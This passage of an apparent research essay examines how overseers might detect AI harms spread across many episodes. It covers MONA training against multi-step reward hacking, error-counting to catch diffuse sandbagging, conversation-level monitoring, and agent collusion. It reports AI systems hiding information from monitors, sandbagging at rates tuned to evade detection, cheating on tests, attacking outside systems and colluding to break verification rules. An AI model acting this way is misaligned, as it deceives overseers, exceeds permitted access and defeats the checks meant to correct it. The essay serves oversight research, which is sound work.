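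In 72 other runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. An AI judge that saw one step at a time caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. The monitor's advantage may come mostly from the type of task rather than from keeping an account. Over all 357 runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded violations in every run of a communication task and 80% of data-handling runs, but in less than 5% of the rest. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs.

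The monitor also records only the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read, not the amount. Its state is the same whether the agent has read one customer's file or ten thousand, so it can't limit harm that builds up through repetition.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide an AI system's risk among its data, hardware and model, and give each a risk budget. A monitor estimates the three risks from the system's behaviour and restricts the system when necessary, for example by requiring human approval for high-risk decisions. They prove that all three risks stay within budget for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the restrictions are effective enough and that the monitor accurately estimates how likely each risk is to exceed its budget.

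The required accuracy is very high. If the designers divide δ equally, each component can have at most a δ/(3T) probability of failing at each step. With δ = 5% and T = 1,000, that limit is one in 60,000, and the monitor's error has to be even smaller. Confirming a failure rate that low with the usual 95% confidence would take about 180,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can run that test directly, because the component risks are generally unobservable.

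The theorem also limits only the risk at each step, not the total harm over all of them. A system that stays just under its limit for a thousand steps can cause a thousand times as much expected harm as it could in one.

### When risks don't add up

Banerjee and Raju extend their result to the total risk by assuming that the total exceeds the sum of the three component risks by at most an interaction error, ε. If the component budgets add up to B, the total then stays below B + ε. They acknowledge that ε may not be small in complex systems, so it may need to be estimated.

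Interactions between episodes can add much more risk than the episodes do individually, because there are so many pairs. Suppose each of 10,000 episodes carries a risk of one in a million, for a total of 1%. Suppose also that each pair adds one in a billion, because two harmless pieces of code occasionally combine into a security hole. There are about 50 million pairs, so they add 5%.

Designers can reduce this by keeping episodes apart. If the same 10,000 episodes are split evenly among 100 projects, and code from different projects can't interact, only 495,000 pairs remain, and they add about 0.05%.

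Sometimes episodes are harmful only in combination. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) measure a leak by how much it improves an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. If a vault has a six-digit code, revealing the first three digits makes a correct guess a thousand times more likely, which is a leak of about 10 bits. Revealing the last three leaks another 10. A budget of 15 bits therefore allows either half but not both, a distinction that labels on single transcripts couldn't make.

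The two leaks add up because the halves are independent, and Issa and colleagues prove that leaks add exactly in such cases. But suppose the system reveals a random six-digit number in one episode and, in another, the sum of that number and the code, with any seventh digit dropped. Each number on its own is random, so each leaks 0 bits. Anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second and open the vault, so together they leak all 20 bits.

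Differential privacy rules this out by requiring fresh noise for every answer, but this system used the same random number twice. An overseer could also measure each leak given everything the system has already revealed, and Issa and colleagues define a version of their measure for this. Whichever number comes later then counts as leaking the full 20 bits. Similarly, each probability in the survival model depends on what came before.

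An overseer who knows the relevant history can usually assign each episode the right amount of risk. But that risk then depends on more than the episode's transcript, which is the same difficulty that hyperproperties raise for verdicts.

Without the history, the overseer could assign every episode an amount of risk based on the most harm it might do in combination with any others. This is safe but wasteful, like flagging every transcript that could be part of a harm. In the advertising auction, honest bidders would use up their risk budgets as fast as dishonest ones.

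Budgets are most reliable when they limit something that designers can count directly, such as money, permissions or customer records. If a company lets its agent pay out no more than $50,000 a month, it can't lose more than that each month through the agent's payments, however the agent divides up the thefts, and nobody has to judge whether any particular payment is a theft. But the limit also counts honest payments, so a company that needs its agent to pay suppliers a million dollars a month has to set the limit at least that high, which leaves room for many thefts of a thousand dollars each.

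## The view that training should remove the incentive instead of detecting the harm

Judges, retraining and risk budgets all need someone to notice the harm, or at least count it. Another approach is to remove the AI system's incentive to learn a harmful plan. In reinforcement learning, a system that does something odd on Monday and gets a high reward on Friday becomes more likely to do the odd thing again. If Friday's reward didn't reinforce Monday's action, training wouldn't teach the system such a plan, even if nobody could tell that the plan was harmful.

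Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic because the system learns from one step at a time. An overseer forecasts how useful each step will be later, and that forecast counts towards the reward so that the system can still do useful long-term work.

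### Rewarding a step for how it looks

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Nobody has an answer key, so the reward for the program depends on how many of the agent's own tests it passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at step i that maximizes the expected value of

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T,

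where r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step of the episode, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds the overseer's approval, A_i:

r_i + A_i.

Suppose careful tests score 0.9 and the program then scores 0.6, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program then scores 1.0. With γ = 1, ordinary training rewards the trivial tests more, by 1.8 to 1.5, while MONA rewards the careful ones more, by 0.9 to 0.8. The overseer only has to rate the trivial tests slightly lower, which it can do without realizing that they are part of a trick.

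Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A single-step hack is one undesired action that gets a high reward. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy that gets a high total reward, with at least two steps that were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that total. For example, writing trivial tests helps an agent earn a high reward only if it also writes a trivial program to pass them. The vault code that leaks in two halves has the same structure.

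MONA targets only multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues think this is still progress, because single-step hacks are usually easier to catch. An agent has fewer ways to fool an overseer in one step than in ten. A long plan can also lead into situations that no human has seen, where overseers can't tell whether a high reward reflects good behavior.

### What the agent gains by controlling

The paper's main theorem is about "control incentives". An agent has a control incentive on something if it could earn more by controlling that thing directly. Let s_i be the state of the world that the agent's action at step i leads to. When an ordinary agent chooses this action, it has a control incentive on every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T. A MONA agent has one on s_i, r_i and A_i, but not on any later state or reward.

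The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive on a variable exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through that variable, to a quantity that training maximizes. Under ordinary training, every later reward is such a quantity. Under MONA, the action still affects later rewards, but training does not maximize them when it adjusts that action.

The agent still has an incentive to control A_i, so it gains by making the overseer think well of its action, whether or not the action deserves it. The theorem also doesn't show that multi-step hacks never happen. The first step of a hack might be the step that looks best, in which case MONA would reward it.

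### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In each setting, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected what the agent learned about earlier steps.

In the first setting, the coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for each problem, and another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

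Daniel Filan questioned this result when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers, on AXRP in 2025. He asked why MONA would lead a model to avoid trivial tests if the score for tests depends only on correctness, since trivial tests should then do as well as careful ones. Lindner replied that the model wasn't inclined to write trivial tests in the first place, and MONA didn't push it to. He also suspected that the grader slightly favoured thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thought the biased grader was realistic, since a human would also find it strange to see the same test over and over. That seems fair, but it means the result depends partly on the overseer favouring thorough tests without being told to.

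In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

The agent given ordinary training made nearly perfect decisions, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never flagged it. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the agent's performance, so the agent was passing on the nationality in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

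In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. According to *MONA three month later*, the team's follow-up post, the results were almost the same. The team suspects that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it found a hidden route first. OpenAI's coding model learned to hide its intent after training against a monitor, but this result suggests that a model can learn to hide information even when no monitor penalizes it for revealing that information.

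The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this. An agent that optimized one step at a time, with approval based on the intended behaviour, pushed in one box and stopped.

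The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's approval in the grid. Agents then needed to look more steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking, but designers who can't recognize the hacking would have trouble finding it.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

The overseer's forecasts would presumably be more accurate if it could see what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task by having a frozen model, which was no longer learning, make a decision from each summary. The approval the agent received then depended on how good that decision was. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but the hacking returned, and the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

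The simulated decision had reintroduced the later reward into the first step. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah therefore insist that approval depend on how good an action seems for the future, without checking what actually happens. The overseer can still think hard about the action and ask the agent to explain its reasons.

The paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is to ask whether the action would help the overseer complete the task in their own way, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Asking how useful the action would be to the agent is less restrictive. A prediction market might forecast outcomes more accurately, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary could correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it came from a trick. The method that depends most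 on outcomes is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer lets the whole episode play out and rewards each step according to the result.

Filan said on AXRP that approval is most likely to go wrong when the overseer foresees that an action will pay off but not that it will do so through a trick. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff has no special reason to approve the action, and one who sees the trick will disapprove. For example, an AI might propose an unusual corporate structure, and the overseer might correctly expect it to be profitable without realizing that the profits will come from fraud. Lindner thought this combination of foresight and ignorance would be rare in people, though he agreed that a prediction market could forecast results well without showing how they would come about.

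Leaving later outcomes out of the reward makes delayed harm harder to deal with. Under MONA, exam results can't affect an AI tutor's reward for a practice session, so the overseer has to know already that handing out answers harms learning. But a school that waits for the exam before rewarding the tutor also rewards anything the tutor did in the meantime to inflate the results. Some researchers take the opposite approach to MONA and recommend showing raters simulated outcomes before they judge.

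### How good the overseer has to be

The core team has moved on to other work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when the overseer is a trained model. Heath trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares the best of these runs with two results from data Google DeepMind released.

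| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer prevented hacking, but the agent trained with it could hardly do the task. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything will also fail to block a camera. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the hacking back, so this result is weak evidence about whether MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

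Even a good overseer may limit what the agent can learn. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, move 37 by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn, since no human overseer would have seen the move's value in advance.

MONA can still do better than copying an expert. Suppose the approval for each action equals the total reward the expert would go on to earn from the resulting position. The paper proves that an agent that maximizes r_i + A_i earns at least as much as the expert. The agent can choose a first move the expert would have overlooked, provided the expert can judge the resulting position. Lindner similarly says that in research he often recognizes a great proposal he wouldn't have thought of himself.

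Nobody knows how large the loss of capability would be in realistic work. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur, which Lindner thought was a great idea. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that he ruled MONA out mainly because it would make systems less capable. The MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because reward hacking still seemed easy enough to detect and fix. Since then, Claude models have broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests.

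### Harm that fits in one step

MONA does not address harmful behavior that is rewarded immediately. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. Flattery is also rewarded in a single step, because the user likes the answer as soon as it arrives.

Designers therefore have to decide how much a system may do in one step. On AXRP, Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up something people can't undo. Designers might let an agent work for an hour instead of a day, then rate its approach to the problem. An hour is too long if the agent can take control of its datacenter in that time. More capable agents need shorter steps, so someone has to give approval more often.

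### What this does for separate episodes

All the hacks in these experiments took place within one episode. MONA prevents rewards at later steps from reinforcing earlier actions, and ordinary training already does the same between episodes because it sums rewards only up to the end of the episode, T. If a coding agent weakens a security check today and an intruder gets in next month, no reward from the break-in is credited to today's action.

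A commenter on Byrnes's post made a similar argument. Rewards depend on what a system did over a limited period, so training should encourage secret power-seeking only if it increases the system's reward within that period. The commenter thought the period was still too short for this in 2025. But as companies train agents on longer tasks, a plan that once needed several episodes may fit into one, and ordinary training can then reward it. MONA would prevent that by keeping the period at one step, however long the task.

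Many spread-out harms don't need a plan. A system that steals a thousand dollars per episode may profit from each theft immediately. An assistant that keeps confirming a user's suspicions can earn a good rating each time. These are repeated single-step hacks, and MONA has no effect on them unless the overseer gives them lower approval.

A patient saboteur is different because it gives up something now for a gain in a later episode. Training doesn't reward this, so the motive would have to come from the model's own goals. *MONA three month later* says that MONA doesn't directly address goals that training instils by accident. In the camera gridworld, MONA did correct an agent that started out blocking the camera, because the agent kept blocking it during training and received less reward as a result. MONA can't correct a model that waits until after training to do harm, so overseers would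 again need a judge who can recognize intent.

Researchers disagree about how likely such goals are. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes one possible kind of AI that chooses whatever brings more reward in the current training episode, and so would have no reason to prepare anything for the next one. But the post also says that real motives will probably be less clear-cut. Byrnes worries that a method meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a model might also reason about its own situation and use a single step to commit its future selves to a plan.

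Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried an experiment closer to the case of separate episodes. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Under MONA they learned from one auction at a time, and under ordinary training they learned from the whole series. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try coordinating, and earned more when they did, but under both methods they ended up bidding as high as they could afford. The researchers call the result inconclusive and mostly blame the training setup.

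Episodes can also affect each other through things that outlast them, such as a memory file or a shared codebase. Suppose an agent leaves itself a note that makes the next task easier to cheat on. If the company rewards each task separately, writing the note earns no reward, although training may still reward a later episode for using it. If the company adds up the rewards from all tasks that share the memory, ordinary training rewards writing the note as well. MONA could remove that incentive by treating each task as one step.

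MONA wouldn't remove incentives that come from outside the training formula. A company might train ten versions of an agent with MONA and keep whichever made the most money over three months. A version that happened to spend January preparing for a dishonest gain in March would be more likely to be kept, even though no single reward encouraged the preparation.

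## Does each episode leave a weak trace that adds up?

Suppose an AI assistant analyses experiments for a research team. An honest assistant gets 2% of its analyses wrong, and a saboteur gets 3% wrong because it adds some errors on purpose. No reviewer can tell a deliberate error from an honest one, but a reviewer who counts the errors will eventually notice that there are too many.

If most slow harms leave a weak trace in each episode, overseers can catch them by pooling evidence from many episodes, even though each transcript passes review on its own. But some harms may leave no trace to pool, and others may be complete before the evidence is strong enough to act on.

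### How quickly suspicion grows

Say the team begins with a 1% suspicion that the assistant is a saboteur, which is odds of 1:99. A saboteur is 1.5 times as likely as an honest assistant to get any given analysis wrong, so one error raises the odds to 1.5:99, or about 1.5%. Each correct analysis lowers the odds by about 1%. After n analyses with e errors, the odds are

(1/99) × (0.03/0.02)^e × (0.97/0.98)^(n−e).

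A saboteur makes three errors in a typical hundred analyses, which raises the odds that it is a saboteur by about 25%. To be 99% sure, the team needs odds of 99:1, or 9,801 times the odds it started with. That takes about 4,150 analyses on average. By then the saboteur has made about 124 errors, 41 more than the 83 an honest assistant would have made.

If the assistant is honest, the chance that the odds ever reach 99:1 and the team accuses it by mistake is at most one in 9,801, however long the team keeps counting.

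A more careful saboteur lasts longer:

| Saboteur's error rate | Analyses needed to reach 99:1 | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,160 | 23 |
| 3% | 4,150 | 41 |
| 2.5% | 15,500 | 78 |
| 2.25% | 60,000 | 150 |

Each time the saboteur halves its excess error rate, the team needs almost four times as many analyses, and the saboteur makes almost twice as many extra errors before the team is sure. If p is the honest error rate and δ is a small excess, the number of analyses needed is roughly

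2p(1 − p) ln(9,801) / δ²,

which is about 0.36/δ² for p = 2%. The saboteur makes δ extra errors per analysis, so it makes about 0.36/δ in total before the team is sure.

Whether counting works therefore depends on how many extra errors it takes to cause the harm. Suppose an attack takes 30. The team would usually catch a saboteur with a 4% error rate after about 23 extra errors, in time to stop the attack. A saboteur with a 3% error rate would finish after 3,000 analyses, before the team had the 4,150 it needs to detect the sabotage.

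An attack that needs 1,000 extra errors is much harder to hide. The saboteur has to keep its error rate down to about 2.036%, and at that rate it needs about 2.8 million analyses to finish. In general, a saboteur can fit about 0.6√N extra errors into N analyses before the team is sure, which is 60 errors in 10,000 analyses and only 600 in a million.

So counting across episodes works well against harms that need a steady share of bad work, but poorly against harms that need only a small, fixed number of bad acts. For example, a saboteur that weakens security checks may need only one weakened check that an intruder can exploit.

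Overseers of AI systems also have an advantage over managers of human employees because every copy of a model follows the same policy. They can therefore add up evidence from thousands of copies that each did a few analyses. But when the company replaces the model, it has to start the count again or assume that the new model has the old one's habits.

### What the reviewers have to know

All these figures assume that a reviewer checks every analysis and always knows whether it is right. If a check takes an hour, 4,150 checks are about two years' work for one person. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, honest and deliberate alike, they need about 8,400 analyses. If they miss all the deliberate errors, they can't tell the two assistants apart, however many analyses they check.

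AI reviewers could check the analyses much faster, but the count would then depend on their honesty. Anthropic has published simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A reviewer with the same goal as the saboteur could remove the evidence by marking a few dozen bad analyses as correct.

The team also has to know that an honest assistant would get 2% wrong. Usually it doesn't, because it has no second copy of the assistant that is certain to be honest. The team can instead compare the assistant's work in the area it might want to sabotage with its work elsewhere. That means estimating two error rates instead of one, which takes about twice as many analyses in each area, or over 16,000 altogether.

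This comparison works only if the two kinds of work are equally difficult. If an honest assistant would get 3% of safety analyses wrong because they are harder, the team will accuse it unfairly. If safety analyses are easier, a saboteur can add errors until its error rates on the two kinds of work match. In both cases, more data only makes the team surer of the wrong conclusion.

A clever saboteur may not need to make extra errors. It could take great care with analyses that don't matter to it and get the important ones wrong, keeping its overall error rate at exactly 2%, so counting errors would never expose it.

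Checking the direction of the errors might reveal sabotage sooner than counting them. Suppose honest errors make a new model look safer half of the time and more dangerous the other half, while a saboteur's errors always make it look safer. Each error that makes the model look safer then doubles the odds of sabotage, and 14 in a row raise them from 1:99 to more than 99:1. At a 2% error rate, 14 errors take about 700 analyses, far fewer than the 4,150 needed to notice a 3% error rate.

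The reviewers do have to think of checking the direction, but they can check many patterns. If they spread their initial suspicion over a thousand possible patterns, each one starts out a thousand times less likely, and ten more doublings make up for that. So 24 errors that all fit one pattern are enough, and finding that many takes about 1,200 analyses.

Honest errors can follow a pattern too. An assistant trained on human approval may favor results people hope for, and counting its errors can't distinguish this bias from sabotage. The distinction might not matter much to the team, because it would want to correct a biased assistant whatever the cause.

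Counting can also catch some harms that can't be identified by judging episodes one at a time. For example, a reviewer who records which half of the vault code each episode reveals will notice when both halves have been revealed. But counting one agent's bids can't expose the rigged advertising auction, because the evidence appears only when someone compares the two agents.

### Reading many conversations together

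AI companies already pool evidence across conversations, mostly to catch people who misuse their models. When Anthropic let Claude operate computers in October 2024, it had to deal with requests that are harmful only in bulk. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

A classifier that scores each request separately can't distinguish these cases. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method that Anthropic used alongside such classifiers:

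1. A language model summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), in a few hundred tokens.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions.
3. If the report looks worrying, a human reads the interactions it refers to and a random sample of the others.

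Human raters judged 96% of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. The overall reports are harder to evaluate, but the team found them highly reliable in practice.

The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions hadn't mentioned them. But apart from the activity of people known to be testing the safeguards, the most harmful behavior it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The post uses the click farm to explain the method and doesn't report catching one.

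This system should detect a click farm easily, because every summary would mention clicking. Slow sabotage is harder to detect, because the first summary may omit the evidence. A summary of a few hundred tokens will probably leave out a slightly weak security check from a long coding session, and a rater could still call the summary complete because the check looks unimportant. If the summaries preserved signs of only one error in ten, the research team in the earlier example would need about 42,000 analyses instead of 4,150.

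Grouping interactions by user is also suited to finding bad users, but a model that sabotages many users' work would leave only a little evidence in each user's report. To catch such a model, overseers could group transcripts by model, by codebase or by type of task.

Anthropic has another system, Clio, that looks for patterns across users. Clio has a model summarize each conversation, then groups similar conversations and gives each group a title (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An analyst can browse the groups without knowing in advance what to look for. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

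In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated, they found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts.

This is strong evidence that a company can find harm across conversations after passing every conversation separately, but it isn't quite evidence that weak traces add up. A request for keywords is hardly suspicious, and the close resemblance between requests exposed the accounts. A spammer who runs many accounts with one program can easily produce such a resemblance. A coding agent that weakens a payment system on Monday and a login page on Tuesday might not, because Clio groups conversations by features such as topic and would probably put these two in different groups.

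Anthropic has also used Clio to find weaknesses in its ordinary classifiers. In one group of conversations about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31%. A judge who relied on those flags would miss most of the conversations, but a group with nearly a third of its conversations flagged would still stand out. This is closer to the hoped-for case, in which individually unreliable verdicts are useful when combined.

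Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and can miss misuse that someone spreads subtly over requests to different models. It also isn't useful for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share. It therefore complements a catastrophe label, which works best on a single extreme case and worst on a faint pattern.

There is less controlled evidence on how much summaries help. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks for AI agents, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor. Other language models monitored the agents and recognized 77% of the harmful tasks on average. Summarizing each step before judging the whole sequence improved this by up to 13%.

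CUAHarm doesn't test whether evidence adds up across episodes. Each agent attempts each task once, in a single session of at most 15 steps, so the summaries combine steps within one episode. Some tasks show why combining steps matters. In one, an agent copies someone's pictures to another folder so that it can secretly upload them later. The copying looks like an ordinary backup, and a monitor given only the commands didn't flag it. A monitor also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning did, but the instruction said to move the files "stealthily", and a saboteur wouldn't reveal the intent so openly.

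The 77% also counts only harmful tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, so part of the gain from summaries could come from monitors flagging more tasks in general, harmful or not. The monitors were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. The gain was larger for the newer of the two Claude monitors compared, which suggests that current models would benefit more from the method.

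### What AI companies conclude about their own research

Slow sabotage matters most where AI systems help decide whether AI systems are safe. Anthropic calls one version "diffuse sandbagging", which is deliberately poor work spread over many tasks. A model might write buggy code, report false data, pursue unpromising ideas or give a researcher the wrong cause for a bug.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude taking actions of its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Diffuse sandbagging was the first of several routes to catastrophe it considered. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* reached nearly the same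 conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic's staff then used most.

Anthropic gave a detailed argument in April 2026, in a risk update for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It listed four reasons for thinking that diffuse sandbagging wouldn't cause major harm, and rated how much each one contributes:

| Reason | Strength |
|---|---|
| The model probably isn't inclined to sandbag | Moderate |
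| Staff check Claude's work anyway, to catch honest errors | Moderate |
| A model that sandbagged regularly would probably mention it in its reasoning, where monitors could see it | Weak |
| Training on coding and machine learning tasks penalizes poor work, and this probably carries over to safety research | Weak |

The first reason assumes that traces add up. Anthropic accepts that rare, mild sandbagging could go unnoticed, but thinks it would matter little. Frequent, severe sandbagging could do real damage, but researchers pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work and would very likely notice it.

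This is right about the direction, but it leaves out the cases in between. In the earlier example, a saboteur with a 2.5% error rate adds 78 errors before a team that checks everything can be sure. Spread evenly over a large research programme, 78 bad analyses are a nuisance, but they could change the decision to release a model if they all concern whether one safety test works.

The evidence is also informal. Anthropic expects researchers to notice bad work as they use it, which is much less sensitive than counting labelled errors. Few people would notice if an assistant went from two mistakes in a hundred to three.

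Its estimate of how much sandbagging could go unnoticed is fairly large. For projects that are the main priority of at least one staff member, it considers sandbagging unlikely to produce a fundamentally wrong conclusion, or to make a specific experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long to implement correctly. That doesn't rule out work taking three times as long. Such a delay could be harmful on its own if it affected only safety research while work on making models more capable continued at full speed.

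Anthropic rates monitoring as weak because sandbagging is simple enough that a model may not need to reason about it in words, which would leave monitors nothing to find. Mythos Preview was also better than earlier models at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic's monitors can find rare events. They found dishonesty or attempts at concealment about one kind of rule-breaking in fewer than two of every million outputs. But a monitor could recognize each of those cases from a single transcript, which isn't possible with diffuse sandbagging.

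The outside reviews add some support, but little on this point. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found several parts of Anthropic's argument weak without further analysis. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence against a model that openly breaks things, but a slow saboteur wouldn't cause a major incident that soon either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it assessed whether AI agents could set themselves up to run without permission, not whether they might do subtly bad research.

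Anthropic's overall verdict has since become slightly less favourable. In June 2026, it corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the document. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the next risk report, published on 14 August, raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from February's "very low" to "low", mainly because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

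The August report also treats diffuse sandbagging differently from most other forms of sabotage. For other harms that people could still reverse, it argues that a misaligned model would probably try several times, and that monitors would see many of the attempts and catch at least one. Even if monitors catch only 10% of attempts, they have about a 96% chance of catching at least one out of 30.

But this argument works because one caught attempt exposes the model. If monitors catch 10% of a sandbagger's errors, each one looks like an honest mistake, and they still need to show that there are too many. Anthropic leaves diffuse sandbagging out of this argument and says separately that it is unlikely to be catastrophic by itself and that people might catch it.

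A company's exposure depends on how much of its research it hands over to AI. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic said in April that it didn't yet rely on Claude for any critical part of its research without human review or other checks. It expects this to change as models become more reliable, which will weaken one of its two stronger reasons.

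More reliable models would also make sabotage easier to detect, provided people still check their work. Suppose an honest assistant gets only 0.2% of analyses wrong and a saboteur again adds one percentage point. To detect this, the team needs about 800 labelled analyses instead of 4,150, and the saboteur makes about 8 extra errors in them instead of 41. But a company with such a reliable assistant has much less reason to pay people to check 800 analyses.

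## Can agents collude without any one transcript showing it?

Two agents that always bid opposite to each other could halve a seller's income while each agent's own record looked honest. But that example assumes that a judge can see only the bids. Real AI agents also write messages, plans and reasoning, and how much these reveal depends on how the agents coordinate:

| Kind of coordination | How it works | What a judge can find in one transcript |
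|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Agents exchange messages and settle on a plan | Usually the plan itself |
| Tacit coordination | Each agent watches the others and learns that competing less hard pays better | Reasons that may sound like ordinary business sense |
| Correlated behaviour | Copies of a model act alike because they had the same training | Possibly nothing |

US antitrust law makes a similar distinction. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that recent court decisions require evidence of an express agreement, and that tacit collusion alone is not illegal. Tacit collusion is also hard to remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react to its prices.

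### Agents that agree openly

Around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They delegated work to each other and attacked the AI company Hugging Face as part of the effort. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." Another, which Redwood Research quotes, wrote, "Wow! Other agent(s) are coordinating!" Anyone who read either transcript would have known the agents were working together.

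Humans couldn't have read all the transcripts in the time available, so the METR team that OpenAI invited to investigate relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. If the model reviewing the transcripts is part of the collusion, even a written agreement could go unreported.

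Agents can also break rules together without discussing it. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a Polish news report, describes an experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which pairs of agents did ten tasks and checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject work that was usually correct and lose a shared bonus.

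Across ten leading models, agents colluded in 94% of the task sequences. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents negotiated openly in 90% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna agents more often joined in after a partner had broken the rule and earned the bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same decision in parallel, without discussing it.

A judge looking for an agreement would find none in the silent pairs. But each transcript shows an agent accepting work without the complete log, so a judge who knows the rule can flag each agent separately. Price collusion is harder to recognize because a firm is usually allowed to charge whatever it likes.

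In theory, agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, much as the model in MONA's loan experiment passed on an applicant's nationality without the monitor noticing.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues published an influential experiment in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each price earns given recent prices. The programs couldn't communicate, and each was designed only to increase its own profit. On average, they still earned more than they would have under competition. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of such studies, notes that this happened even with four firms.

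These programs produced no text, so a judge reading one program's record would have found only numbers. The evidence of collusion was in how the firms' prices moved together. When one firm cut its price, the other appeared to punish it by charging low prices for several periods before gradually raising them again.

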